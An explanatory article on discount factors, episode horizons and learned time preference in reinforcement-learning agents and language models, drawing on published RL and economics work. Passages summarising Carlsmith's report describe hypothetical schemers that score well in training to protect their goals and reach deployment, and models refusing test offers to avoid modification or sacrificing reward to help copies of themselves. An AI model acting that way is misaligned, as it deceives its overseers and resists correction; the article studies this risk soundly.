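# Time preferences in AI systems: how training horizons and discount factors shape what models learn

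## Discounting, horizons and episodes

Time preference is how much an agent's valuation of an outcome depends on when the outcome occurs. A person who takes $100 today over $120 next month gives the present more weight than a person who waits for the $120. Economists and psychologists have long studied such choices in people and animals.

The same question arises for AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) takes actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that brought more reward. Rewards arrive at different times, so the training algorithm needs a rule for adding them up, which its designers choose, often for mathematical convenience. The trained system then makes its own choices between sooner and later outcomes. Its learned time preference is the weighting that best describes those choices, and it may differ from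 the rule used in training.

### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

A discount function gives, for each delay t, the present weight of one unit of reward that arrives after that delay. Reinforcement learning normally uses the exponential form:

D(t) = γ^t

Here γ (gamma) is the training discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 by which the algorithm multiplies reward for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward ten steps away counts for about 90% of its face value and a reward a hundred steps away for about 37%. The main alternative is the hyperbolic form:

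D(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

A higher discount rate k makes the curve steeper, which means less patience. With k = 0.2 per day, a reward loses half its value over the first five days of delay and half of what remains over the next ten, whereas on an exponential curve every halving takes the same time. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) cite many experiments in which humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount hyperbolically, though they note some debate over how accurate the hyperbolic model is.

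The two curves differ most visibly when a choice is near. Fedus and colleagues imagine a stranger who offers 1 million dollars now or 1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million, but many would wait the extra day if the offer were 1 million in 365 days or 1.1 million in 366 days. The table shows the present value of these two rewards to the chooser, in dollars, as the dates approach.

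| Days until the 1 million | Hyperbolic (k = 0.2): 1 million | Hyperbolic: 1.1 million a day later | Exponential (γ = 0.99 per day): 1 million | Exponential: 1.1 million a day later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 365 | 13,514 | 14,825 | 25,518 | 27,789 |
| 30 | 142,857 | 152,778 | 739,700 | 805,534 |
| 5 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 950,990 | 1,035,628 |
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 916,667 | 1,000,000 | 1,089,000 |

A year out, the hyperbolic chooser plans to wait for the larger sum. Five days out, the chooser values the two sums equally, and after that prefers the million, even though the offer is the same. When the rewards are a year off, one more day raises the denominator, 1 + kt, from 74 to 74.2, far too little to cancel a 10% bonus. When the first reward is immediate, one more day raises it from 1 to 1.2, which outweighs the bonus. Economists call the extra weight on immediate reward present bias.

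For the exponential chooser, the later sum is worth 1.1 × γ times the earlier one at every distance, or 8.9% more when γ = 0.99. A less patient exponential chooser, with γ below about 0.91 per day, would take the million at every distance. Neither changes its choice as the payments get closer. Fedus and colleagues credit the economist Strotz (1955) with proving that only the exponential curve has this consistency.

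That proof assumes that the chooser restarts the discount curve from the present moment each time. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), instead attaches each weight to a fixed time step, so the reward at step 500 has the same weight whether the agent looks at it from step 1 or step 499. The agent's preferences then don't reverse, whatever the shape of the curve.

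### The effective horizon

An exponential weight never reaches zero, but rewards beyond some delay, called the effective horizon, add almost nothing to the total. People compute this horizon in two ways, with results that differ by a factor of about three.

A quick way to measure the horizon is to add up all the weights, which gives 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 the sum is 100, so a reward of 1 on every step forever is worth as much as 100 such rewards without discounting, and practitioners call this a horizon of 100 steps. But those first 100 steps carry only 63% of the total weight. Leike defines the horizon more strictly, as the smallest number of steps that includes all but a chosen share ε of the weight. The first n steps hold a share 1 − γ^n, so this horizon is log ε / log γ, rounded up. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05 it is 299 steps. With the same ε, the two measures give 10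 and 29 steps for γ = 0.9, and 1,000 and 2,995 steps for γ = 0.999, so small changes in γ near 1 change the horizon a great deal.

The horizon is called "effective" because a reward beyond it can still matter if it is large enough. At γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 1 in 23,000, so it would have to be more than 23,000 times as large as an immediate reward to outweigh it. A hyperbolic curve has no effective horizon in Leike's sense, because the sum of its weights, 1/(1 + kt), grows without limit over endless time, and so no finite period contains 95% of the total weight. A plain cut-off is the other extreme, weighting every reward equally up to a last step and ignoring later rewards.

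### Episodes, and how reward reaches an action

An episode is the stretch of interaction over which training adds up the reward that reinforces an action. For a chess program, it is usually one game. Other tasks, such as running a chemical plant, have no natural end, so an undiscounted sum of rewards could grow to infinity. With a discount factor γ below 1 and rewards of limited size, the discounted sum stays finite. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online introduction to reinforcement learning, distinguishes between two totals that an agent might maximise, the undiscounted sum over a fixed number of steps and the discounted sum over an unlimited number.

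Policy-gradient methods, a common family of algorithms, use reward to adjust the agent's policy, a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. The agent plays through some episodes, and the algorithm records its actions and the rewards that followed. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a later chapter of the same course, derives an update that raises the probability of each action in proportion to the total reward that came after it in the episode. Rewards from before the action are left out because the action could not have caused them. Most versions first subtract the reward that the agent would have received on average from that situation, so an action that did worse than usual becomes less likely. Discounting reduces how much later rewards add to the total. If an action brings nothing immediately, nothing on the next step and 10 on the step after, the total is 10 without discounting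 and 8.1 with γ = 0.9. A reward that arrives after the episode ends is not in the total, so the action gets no credit for it.

### The stages of language-model training

Developers apply reinforcement learning to language models late in training. They begin with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. This stage has no rewards and no γ, though the text includes plenty of writing about saving, waiting and impatience. The pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large pretrained model that correctly names the American president of 2006 and then continues with unrelated facts about legislation and the calendar. Next, instruction tuning trains the model to imitate example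 answers to questions and requests.

Reinforcement learning comes next and takes two main forms. In preference tuning, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, called a reward model, is trained to predict their choices. Its score serves as the reward. With verifiable rewards, a program checks whether the result is correct, for instance the answer to a mathematics problem. Reasoning training is a version of this second form in which the model writes out long working before it answers. Tülu 3, an openly documented model, was trained on roughly a million instruction examples, a million preference pairs and 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. Lambert notes that developers of the leading commercial models publish much less. Outsiders who want to explain a model's patience therefore often cannot look up the γ or the episode length used in its training.

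The textbook agent with γ = 0.99 is a poor model of this last stage. Lambert explains that in the usual set-up for training on human preferences, an episode is one prompt and one response, the reward is for the whole response, and γ is 1, so there is no discounting. A conversation of several turns can also be treated as one longer episode. Many set-ups penalise the model for moving far from its starting point, which makes habits from pretraining more likely to survive, but Lambert reports that reasoning training often drops this penalty.

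### Discount factor, episode length and learned preference

Episode length and the discount factor γ both limit how much later rewards count in training, though these settings may not show how patient the trained model is. Suppose an agent trains in 50-step episodes with γ = 0.99. Seen from the first step, a reward on the last step keeps 61% of its weight, while a reward that would have come on step 51 has none. Episode length is the main limit here, because the agent would get no credit for anything after step 50 even if γ were raised to 1. If γ stays at 0.99 but the episodes last 5,000 steps, discounting becomes the main limit, and the last few thousand steps hardly matter to the first action.

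A discount factor γ that appears in a configuration file may not be part of the stated objective. OpenAI notes that practitioners often set up an algorithm to maximise the undiscounted total reward but still use a discount factor in its value estimates, which are forecasts of future reward. In such cases, γ is there partly to make learning steadier.

The episode that designers choose may differ from the span over which training actually pressures the model to optimise. In his report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith calls the first the "intuitive episode", a natural-looking unit at the end of which designers give reward, and the second the "incentivized episode". In his example, designers treat each day as an episode, and each day an agent can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. If training pushed the agent to give the points away, the incentivized episode would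 be longer than a day. Carlsmith cites experiments by Krueger and colleagues (2020) in which simple policy-gradient agents learned to keep the point. Some agents trained by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, learned to give the points away about 90% of the time, even though the algorithm was supposed to ignore reward from later days. Designers therefore have to check the details of the algorithm, because defining an episode as a day doesn't ensure that training optimises only over that day.

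Learned time preference is a property of the finished model that isn't specified in the code, so researchers have to infer it from the model's choices. Carlsmith gives the example of a model trained to collect gold coins within a ten-minute window. The model could learn the goal of collecting coins in the next ten minutes, or the goal of collecting coins over all time. Both goals might earn the same reward in training, in which case the reward wouldn't favor the shorter one. Carlsmith claims only that the longer goal is possible. How tightly the discount factor γ constrains what a model learns is a separate question.

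### Tokens, steps, turns and calendar time

A discount factor, γ, applies once per step, and the designer decides what counts as a step. McGill University's *Lecture 5* (2026), from a course on reinforcement learning, treats dialogue as a learning problem in which one action is the "next word/sentence". That choice alone changes what γ means. If γ is 0.99 and each token is a step, a reward 500 tokens away keeps less than 1% of its weight. A reward five turns away keeps 95% if each turn is a step, even though those turns may contain thousands of tokens.

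Calendar time is another measure, and it can vary almost independently of tokens, steps and turns. A language model working as an agent might write 400 tokens of reasoning and then start a computation that takes six hours. That counts as 400 tokens, one step and no turns, since the user has not spoken. The 299-step horizon of γ = 0.99 is about five minutes if a step lasts a second and nearly ten months if a step lasts a day.

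When a researcher asks a chatbot whether it would take 100 dollars today or 120 in a month, the month exists only as words in the prompt, and the model answers within a few tokens. The answer reveals a stated time preference. A researcher can fit a discount rate k per day to a series of such answers, but no formula converts that k into a γ per token. In a game where the model must pass up a small reward on one move to get a larger one ten moves later, the delay takes up actual steps, and the model's moves reveal an enacted time preference. Stated and enacted preferences could differ in the same model.

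### Why the end of the episode matters for safety

Training alters a model that scores badly. If a model gives weight to outcomes after its episode and can tell that it is in training, it therefore has a reason to score well, whatever it would otherwise do. A good score helps it keep its goals and reach deployment, where it can act on them. Carlsmith calls models that play along with training in this way, as part of an attempt to gain power, schemers. Their good behaviour in training would be poor evidence of how they behave afterwards. A model that gives no weight to anything beyond the episode lacks this reason to score well, because the benefit would come after the episode ends.

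## What a training discount factor does and does not fix

The training discount factor γ helps determine which actions training reinforces. But many values of γ reinforce the same actions, so an agent's behaviour in its training tasks may reveal little about which γ was used. The discount factor has no direct influence on choices that never came up in training, where the agent follows whatever rule it learned.

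### One choice, many discount factors

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 10 now or 12 after 5 steps. With exponential discounting, the later reward is worth 12 × γ^5, which exceeds 10 whenever γ is above (10/12)^(1/5), or about 0.964. Waiting is worth 10.30 at γ = 0.97 and 11.94 at γ = 0.999. Training reinforces waiting in both cases, so both agents end up waiting, though the wider margin at 0.999 may speed up the learning.

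If the offer changes to 10 now or 12 after 50 steps, the threshold rises to (10/12)^(1/50), about 0.996. The later reward is worth 2.62 at γ = 0.97 and 11.41 at γ = 0.999. If each agent's learned time preference matched its training γ, the 0.97 agent would take the 10 and the 0.999 agent would wait. But training on the 5-step choice alone only reinforced waiting. Many decision rules lead to waiting in that choice, so the training did not push either agent's time preference to match its γ.

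| Rule that the agent might have learned | 10 now or 12 after 5 steps | 10 now or 12 after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.97 | waits (12 is worth 10.30) | takes the 10 (12 is worth 2.62) |
| Exponential, γ = 0.999 | waits (11.94) | waits (11.41) |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.02 per step | waits (10.91) | takes the 10 (6.00) |
| Ignore everything after 20 steps | waits (12) | takes the 10 (0) |
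| Take the larger number | waits | waits |

The rule in the bottom row does not use the delay, and an agent trained at 0.97 could learn it as easily as one trained at 0.999. Which rule a neural network learns depends on other things, such as its architecture, its starting weights and the rest of its training tasks.

Adding the 50-step choice to the training tasks would separate 0.97 from 0.999, because the two values would then lead training to reinforce different actions, but it would not separate 0.999 from 0.9999. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, cite the general result, called Blackwell optimality, that in any problem with finitely many situations and actions, every γ between some threshold and 1 has the same optimal policies. The threshold is 0.964 for the 5-step choice and 0.996 for the two choices together.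 So even perfect training only bounds γ. An agent that waits 5 steps but refuses to wait 50 acts as if its γ were between 0.964 and 0.996, and narrowing that range requires more choices at other delays.

### Why designers choose a γ they do not mean

Designers often set γ below 1 without wanting an impatient agent. A reward 500 steps away also depends on chance and later decisions, so it is a noisy guide to whether the present action was good. A lower γ reduces this noise. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) list noise reduction among several purposes γ serves at once, along with expressing a time preference and allowing for an unknown stopping time. They complain that researchers typically treat γ as a setting to tune, with little thought for how it affects the learned policy.

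Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show how closely a low γ can resemble a purely statistical device. They study temporal-difference learning, a standard way to estimate V(s), the future reward to expect from a situation s. After each step the algorithm adjusts its estimate in proportion to

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward just received and s′ is the next situation. Suppose the designers actually care about a higher discount factor, γₑ. Multiplying the expression by γₑ/γ and rearranging gives

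[(γₑ/γ)r + γₑV(s′) − V(s)] − ((γₑ − γ)/γ)V(s)

The part in square brackets is the ordinary adjustment for γₑ, with rewards scaled up. The rest pulls every estimate towards zero, exactly as a penalty on large estimates would. Such a penalty is a form of regularisation, which statisticians use to stop a model from fitting the noise in a small sample. With γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the rewards grow by 10% and the pull is a tenth of the current estimate. If the designers also adjust the learning rate, a learner with γ = 0.9 has the same estimates at every update as a learner with γ = 0.99, the scaled rewards and the penalty. The estimates are therefore equally consistent with describing the training run as short-sighted or as patient but cautious.

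Amit and colleagues then trained simulated robots on at most 200,000 steps of experience and scored them on total reward with no discounting. With the full 200,000 steps, values of γ around 0.99 worked best. With less experience, lower values generally did better, such as γ = 0.8 in a task with a four-legged robot, though the benefit varied a good deal from task to task. At γ = 0.8 the weights on all future rewards add up to 5, yet the robot's score counted every step of the episode equally. Such a low γ can still work when the actions that pay off over the next few steps also pay off later, as is plausible for walking. In a task that required an early sacrifice, the same γ could lower the score substantially.

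Similar reasoning applies to agents that plan ahead using a model of their environment. Jiang and colleagues (2015), cited by Amit and colleagues, found that planning with a low discount factor can improve results when the agent has little data to estimate that model from. A poor model's errors accumulate over a long plan, and a low γ limits their effect.

Noise may not be the only reason that training with a discount factor below 1 helps. Zhang and colleagues trained simulated robots with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular policy-gradient method, and again scored them without discounting. They tried five values of γ from 0.95 to 1 in the value estimates, and the best was always below 1. They then used extra samples at each step to train the part of the agent that estimates value, which should have reduced the noise. This made performance significantly worse in four of six tasks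 at γ = 1, but mostly did no harm at γ = 0.99. They suggest that useful internal features are harder for a network to learn when it has to predict rewards over a long horizon.

Even designers who intend γ to express a preference may find that no fixed value fits. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that nobody has established a fixed discount factor as a general model of preferences, including human ones. He imagines an agent walking forever along a cliff with three parallel paths, able to jump down a level but never to climb back. He gives each of seven routes a value, and these values do not look irrational. But if rewards are chosen to fit five of the routes at γ = 0.9, the other two come out in the wrong order, and no other fixed γ below 1 fixes this. Pitis also proves that, for preferences that meet his conditions, some set of rewards with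 a fixed γ gives the best policy its correct value, though it may give worse policies the wrong values.

### The discount that policy-gradient methods leave out

In a policy-gradient method, γ belongs in two places. To increase the discounted total from the start of an episode, the algorithm should add up, over every step t,

γ^t × Q(t) × (the change that makes the action at step t more likely)

Q(t) is the total reward expected after the action at step t, discounted from that step. The γ inside Q(t) limits how far ahead rewards are credited to an action. The outer weight, γ^t, shrinks the adjustment for late actions, because better behaviour late in the episode adds little to a total discounted from the start. At γ = 0.99, an action at step 300 would count about 5% as much as an action at step 0.

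Most implementations leave out the outer weight. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library and found that all of them omit it, though only one of the eight accompanying papers mentions this. Omitting the weight is appealing because designers usually want good behaviour at step 300 too, but the algorithm then no longer follows the gradient of the discounted total. Nota and Thomas prove that for every γ below 1, there are tasks in which the update is not the gradient of any function of the policy. In those tasks, one can't infer the agent's training objective from its γ.

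The update can also lead to the worst possible policy, whether or not rewards are discounted. In one of the paper's examples, γ is 0, so each action gets credit only for its immediate reward, and the agent has to use the same probabilities for actions A and B in every situation. At the first choice, A pays +1 and B pays −1. At the second, A pays −2 and then +100 on the next step, while B pays +2 and then −100. With the outer weight, the second choice would have no effect, and the agent would learn A from the first. The update omits that weight, so both choices count equally. The immediate rewards favour A by 2 at the first choice and B by 4 at the second, so training drives the agent towards always choosing B. Its undiscounted total approaches −99 and its discounted total approaches −1.

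Nota and Thomas chose γ = 0 for simplicity and note that similar cases arise in long tasks with γ at 0.99 or higher. Their proof covers the basic update, but complete algorithms such as PPO add other features. They also acknowledge that methods without the outer weight have worked well in practice, for reasons that remain unclear. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) proves that the error, measured against the gradient of the undiscounted total, is at most proportional to 1 − γ, so it shrinks as γ approaches 1.

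Zhang and colleagues compared the two versions of PPO in 12 combinations of a simulated robot and a value of γ. The usual version, without the outer weight, did better in 8 of the 12, even when scored on the discounted total. They then altered the tasks so that the sign of the reward flipped once γ^t fell below 0.05, which happens at about step 300 for γ = 0.99. Rewards after the flip should have little effect on an agent trained for the discounted total. The usual version did much worse than the exact version in 10 of the 12 altered tasks, because its late adjustments carried full weight and disrupted what it had learned about the early steps. Two agents configured with the same γ and trained in the same environment can therefore behave quite differently.

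### Recovering a discount function from behaviour

If the configuration file is a poor guide, one could try to work backwards from an agent's choices. Inverse reinforcement learning does something similar by assuming a discount function and a model of how the agent chooses, then inferring rewards that would explain its behaviour. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how much behaviour can reveal even with unlimited data. It proves that in nearly any task with a guaranteed end, different sets of rewards can produce identical behaviour under one discount function and different behaviour under another, provided the two functions treat the first step of delay differently. Someone who fits rewards to a hyperbolic agent therefore can't rely on them to predict what a patient exponential agent would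 do.

This result assumes that the discount function is known and concerns the rewards. Skalse and Abate do not prove that the discount function is unrecoverable, and they leave the case in which the observer assumes the wrong one to further work. For simple choices, though, the discount function can be unrecoverable too. The agent with γ = 0.97 that values the two rewards at 10 and 12 makes the same choice at every delay as an agent with γ = 0.941 that values them at 100 and 144. Both wait 5 steps but not 50. The second agent's numbers are the squares of the first's, and squaring positive numbers never changes which is larger. The same holds for any positive power and any number of rewards, as long as each option is a single reward on a single date. Unless the observer knows how much more the agent values the larger reward than the smaller one, such choices fit any γ between 0 and 1 equally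 well.

Options that combine several rewards can break the tie, because the square of a sum is not the sum of the squares. Knowing the agent's values would also help, but designers know only the rewards that the algorithm gave. They want to find out, among other things, how the trained model values those outcomes.

Even complete knowledge of an agent's rewards may not be enough to predict its behavior if its preferences change over time, because it can handle that change in different ways. Skalse and Abate describe an agent that can buy a gym membership (−1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (+30). At either of the first two steps, it can go home instead, for a reward of 0. The agent discounts hyperbolically, with k = 1 per step. At the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so buying looks worthwhile. Once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2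 = −1, so going home looks better.

A resolute hyperbolic agent sticks to its first plan and exercises. A naive one buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated one foresees that it would go home and never buys. Exponential agents with the same rewards buy and exercise if γ is above about 0.59, and otherwise go straight home. So an agent that exercises could be a resolute hyperbolic agent or a fairly patient exponential one, and an agent that goes straight home could be a sophisticated hyperbolic agent or an impatient exponential one. Only buying the membership and then going home rules out exponential discounting. A model that shows no preference reversals may still discount hyperbolically if it can plan around its own future choices.

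### When γ is 1 and the clock counts tokens

Preference tuning of language models usually sets γ to 1, which makes the two versions of the policy-gradient update the same and removes the mismatch. Lambert's description of this set-up does not show what γ developers use for long, multi-turn agent tasks, where a value below 1 could again help reduce noise.

With γ = 1 and one reward for the whole response, a correct answer after 5,000 tokens earns as much as a correct answer after 500, unless the designers add a length penalty or limit. The objective still has a cut-off at the end of the episode, after which no reward counts. This cut-off is compatible with a model that cares only about the current response, one that cares about the next ten responses, or one that cares about all of them, as long as nothing in training makes these models act differently.

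If a designer set γ below 1 and measured delay in tokens, training could even strongly favour the slower of two plans. At γ = 0.99 per token, a plan that took 100 tokens and then a week's wait for a laboratory result would keep about 37% of its reward, while a plan that took 1,000 tokens and finished within a minute would keep about 0.004%. If γ were 1, both plans would keep their full reward. Neither value of γ trains the model to discount a week's delay by any particular amount, so if the model prefers money today to money next week, that preference must come from somewhere else, such as the human writing in its pretraining data.

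### Beyond the last reward

What a model values beyond the period that training rewards depends on how its values extrapolate, and there are arguments on both sides. Carlsmith argues that goals don't come with time limits by default. A model trained on mathematics problems might naturally learn the goal of solving the problem in front of it. Giving it five minutes per problem doesn't mean it stops caring after five minutes whether someone solves the problem. He compares this to people who discount the future because it is uncertain or out of their control, not because they think it matters less.

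This is a more realistic case of the table's bottom row. As in his gold-coin example, a goal with a time limit and a goal without one can earn the same reward. The argument holds up to that point, but to conclude that the goal without a limit is more likely, one must also assume that networks learn such goals more easily, and neither γ nor the episode length is evidence about that.

A goal can also have no time limit and still not concern future outcomes. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that wants its answer to be honest and doesn't care what the answer causes. When reward depends only on the text of a response, this kind of goal could fit the training data just as well as the goal of getting problems solved.

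Carlsmith also explains why training might work against concern for later outcomes. Suppose the mathematics model spends its five minutes writing a letter to persuade the world to solve the problem within the next century, because it calculates that this makes a solution more likely. It gets no credit for the letter and loses the reward for an answer, so training makes such letters less likely. Designers can create these conflicts on purpose. If they suspect that a model has learned to pursue gold coins over all time, they can let it give up coins now for more coins after the episode, and penalise it for doing so.

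The penalty works only if the conflict occurs in training and the model acts on its long-term goal. A model that answers the question correctly and also cares about the next century loses no reward. Carlsmith adds that such a model still wastes effort on consequences that training ignores. This may reduce its reward only slightly when γ is 1 and there is no penalty for using more tokens, and by more when the designers penalize length or the extra reasoning leads to mistakes. If several copies of a model work on one program and each is rewarded only for its own part, a copy that stops to help the others earns less reward, so conflicts between episodes would arise without anyone planning them.

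Carlsmith is also more hopeful about these offers when they are made before the model understands that it is in training. Once it understands this, a model whose goal is to get coins over all time might turn the offer down to protect that goal. Training would then have changed the model's behavior in the test but not its goal.

The units in which a model measures time complicate both sides of this question. Carlsmith suggests that a model may measure time in simulated steps, tokens or clicks, and never form a goal defined in calendar time. Suppose a model learns to finish its tasks within 100 clicks, which takes ten minutes in training. If a person has to approve every click in deployment, those 100 clicks could take a month. Carlsmith thinks this uncertainty about units makes goals that outlast the episode more likely, because what counts as beyond the episode depends on calendar time.

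The mix-up could also produce a model that cares only about the near future but still cares about reward outside its own episode. For example, a model might value the reward of every copy of itself, but only over the next hour. It might then give up reward in its own episode to help other copies that are running now, and training would penalise it for that. Unlike a model with long-term goals, it would have little reason to hide this preference, because any modification would mostly take effect after the hour was up.

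Longer episodes let training account for later consequences, but there is still a point beyond which it ignores them. If an episode lasts a month, training can penalise a model for ignoring what happens three weeks later, but it gives the model no reason to care about the distant future. Carlsmith still suspects that longer episodes make goals that extend beyond the episode somewhat more likely, because the model practises reasoning about distant consequences. He calls part of this a hazy intuition that he doesn't know how to justify.

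Designers can also train for long-term results without waiting for them. In Carlsmith's example, a company wants a model that maximises profit over the next year, but year-long episodes would take too long. The company could reward the model today according to how much profit its evaluators expect its actions to bring. With hour-long episodes and a γ of 1, the model could still learn to care about profit a year away, or it could learn merely to impress the evaluators. If it does learn to care about later results, how far ahead it looks will depend mainly on how far ahead the evaluators looked when they gave the reward.

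## Discounting as the expectation of being stopped

An agent may take a small reward now because later rewards matter less to it, or because it expects something to stop it before they arrive. Both reasons lead to the same choices if the chance of being stopped is the same at every step, but they can lead to different choices if that chance changes.

### Survival in place of discounting

Suppose an agent values a reward equally whenever it comes, but has only a probability γ of continuing after each step. It collects the reward at step t only if it survives t steps, which has probability γ^t. The total it can expect is therefore

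r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

An agent that does not discount but has a 1 − γ chance of being stopped after each step maximises the same expected sum as an agent that is certain to continue but multiplies reward by γ for each step of delay. Fedus and colleagues, who cite Lattimore and Hutter (2011) for the idea, prove that the two agents put the same value on every action in every situation. With γ = 0.99, the agent that may be stopped runs for an average of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 steps, counting the first. About half of such agents stop within 69 steps, and about 5% survive 299 steps, the stricter effective horizon for the same γ.

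Economists had already reasoned this way about human lifetimes. Yaari (1965) showed that a consumer who doesn't know when he will die has reason to discount future consumption for the risk of death, on top of any impatience. Blanchard (1985) simplified this by assuming a constant risk, so that a person with a 2% chance of dying each year always expects to live about 50 more years. If that person's impatience is 1% a year, the total discount rate is about 3%. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) finds a similar sum in evolutionary biology, where later offspring lose value at a rate equal to the death rate plus the population's growth rate.

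The equivalence holds only if stopping is worth exactly 0, the agent can't affect its chance of continuing, and it cares only about the expected total. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 after ten steps is worth 34.9 to both agents. But the impatient agent is sure to get the reward, while the agent that might be stopped has a 35% chance of 100 and a 65% chance of nothing, so they would value it differently if they disliked risk. Pitis also allows a discount factor that depends on the situation and can temporarily exceed 1, in which case it can't be a survival probability.

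### An unknown hazard rate

Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, considers a chooser that doesn't know how great the risk is. The hazard rate, λ, is the chance per unit of time that the process ends. If λ is known and constant, the probability of surviving to time t is e^(−λt), which is γ^t with γ = e^(−λ). Now suppose that the agent thinks low hazard rates are more likely than high ones, with the probability density

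p(λ) = (1/k) e^(−λ/k)

This is an exponential distribution with mean k. To find its overall chance of surviving to time t, the agent averages the survival curves for all possible values of λ, giving each the weight p(λ):

∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) ∫₀^∞ e^(−λ(t + 1/k)) dλ = (1/k) × 1/(t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt)

This is the hyperbolic discount function, and its discount rate k is the hazard rate that the agent expects at the start. The agent discounts hyperbolically only because it doesn't know the true hazard rate, and it has no inherent preference for earlier rewards.

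An example with two possible risks shows why averaging flattens the discount curve. Suppose an agent's chance of continuing is either 0.5 or 0.99 per step, and it considers the two equally likely. Its chance of surviving the first step is 74.5%. If it survives ten steps, its chance of surviving the eleventh is 98.9%, because an agent with the lower chance would almost certainly have stopped by then. Moving a reward from now to step 1 therefore reduces its value by about 25%, while moving it from step 10 to step 11 reduces its value by about 1%. The 2017 paper *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* attributes to Weitzman the general result that someone unsure which exponential rate is right should use the lowest possible one for the far-distant future.

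Other beliefs about the hazard rate lead to other discount curves. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) uses a gamma distribution, which includes Sozou's exponential distribution as a special case, and obtains the curve 1/(1 + t/β)^α, where α and β set the shape of the belief. As the belief narrows around a single hazard rate, the curve approaches exponential discounting.

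A hyperbolic discount curve is weak evidence that a chooser is unsure about the hazard, because other assumptions also produce that curve. *Microfoundations of Discounting* (2019) describes a model by Dasgupta and Maskin in which the hazard is constant but the payment may come early. It also describes how biologists have long derived hyperbolic discounting by assuming that animals maximise their gains per unit of time.

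It is also unclear how much of human impatience comes from hazards. Tannira and Bettencourt report that mortality alone predicts discount rates 10 to 100 times lower than those observed in people and animals. Other risks may account for part of the gap, since a reward can disappear while the chooser survives. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the examples of a debtor who defaults and an animal that raids another's food store. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* splits Sozou's explanation into the assumptions that people's confidence in getting a reward falls hyperbolically with delay and that they value the reward at its size times that confidence. Under the second assumption, delay lowers a reward's value only by lowering people's confidence that they will get it. A researcher could test both assumptions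 by asking people which payment they would choose and how likely they think they are to receive each one.

### Learning the hazard by surviving

An agent that is unsure of its hazard rate learns something each time it survives. After surviving for a time s, it should multiply its belief in each λ by e^(−λs), the probability of surviving that long at that rate. In Sozou's case the new belief is again exponential, with mean

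k/(1 + ks)

If k starts at 0.2 per day, it falls to 0.1 after 5 days and to 0.02 after 45. The agent still discounts hyperbolically, but less and less steeply.

This learning removes the preference reversal in the example of the stranger who offers 1 million dollars in 365 days or 1.1 million in 366. With k = 0.2 per day, the chooser plans to wait for the larger sum. If the offer still stands on day 365, the expected hazard rate has fallen to 0.2/74, or about 0.0027 per day. The 1.1 million a day later is then worth about 1.097 million, so the chooser waits as planned. If a new stranger offered 1 million that day or 1.1 million the next, the chooser would know nothing about him, so the expected rate would be 0.2 again and the chooser would take the million.

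Uncertainty about the hazard can therefore explain why people treat near and distant offers differently. But if someone abandons an old plan as the date approaches, either they haven't learned from the offer still being available or there is another cause, such as present bias.

Fedus and colleagues reverse Sozou's argument by starting with a discount function and treating it as preparation for hazards that the agent won't meet in training. An agent trained with hyperbolic discounting and no hazard should value actions as an undiscounted agent would if each episode began with a hazard rate drawn from Sozou's distribution. They built agents to test this idea, which they expect to help only when the hazard rate is unknown and the agent must choose between small near rewards and larger distant ones.

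Moghimi and colleagues object that these agents use one decision rule throughout the episode, although the best rule under hyperbolic discounting changes over time. An agent that has survived to step 50 has evidence that its hazard is low, so it should be more willing to wait than it was at step 1.

### When the agent learns that it will continue

Impatience and expected termination have different consequences when an agent moves to a setting where it is likely to continue. Suppose three agents can each take 10 now or 12 after 5 steps. At first, all three multiply a reward's value by 0.9 for each step of delay, though for different reasons. They value the later reward at 7.09, so they take the 10. They then learn that their chance of continuing is 0.999 per step.

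| Why the agent discounts | Value of the 12 at first | Value after the news | Choice after the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects to stop (survival chance 0.9) | 7.09 | 11.94 | waits |
| Impatient (weight 0.9, certain to continue) | 7.09 | 7.05 | takes the 10 |
| Both (weight 0.95, survival chance 0.947) | 7.09 | 9.24 | takes the 10 |

The agent that expected to stop now waits for the 12, because it expects 1,000 steps instead of 10. It still values 10 and 12 the same as before. The impatient agent's choice doesn't change, because its discounting never depended on its chance of survival. The agent with both motives becomes more patient and would now wait 3 steps for the 12, but not 5.

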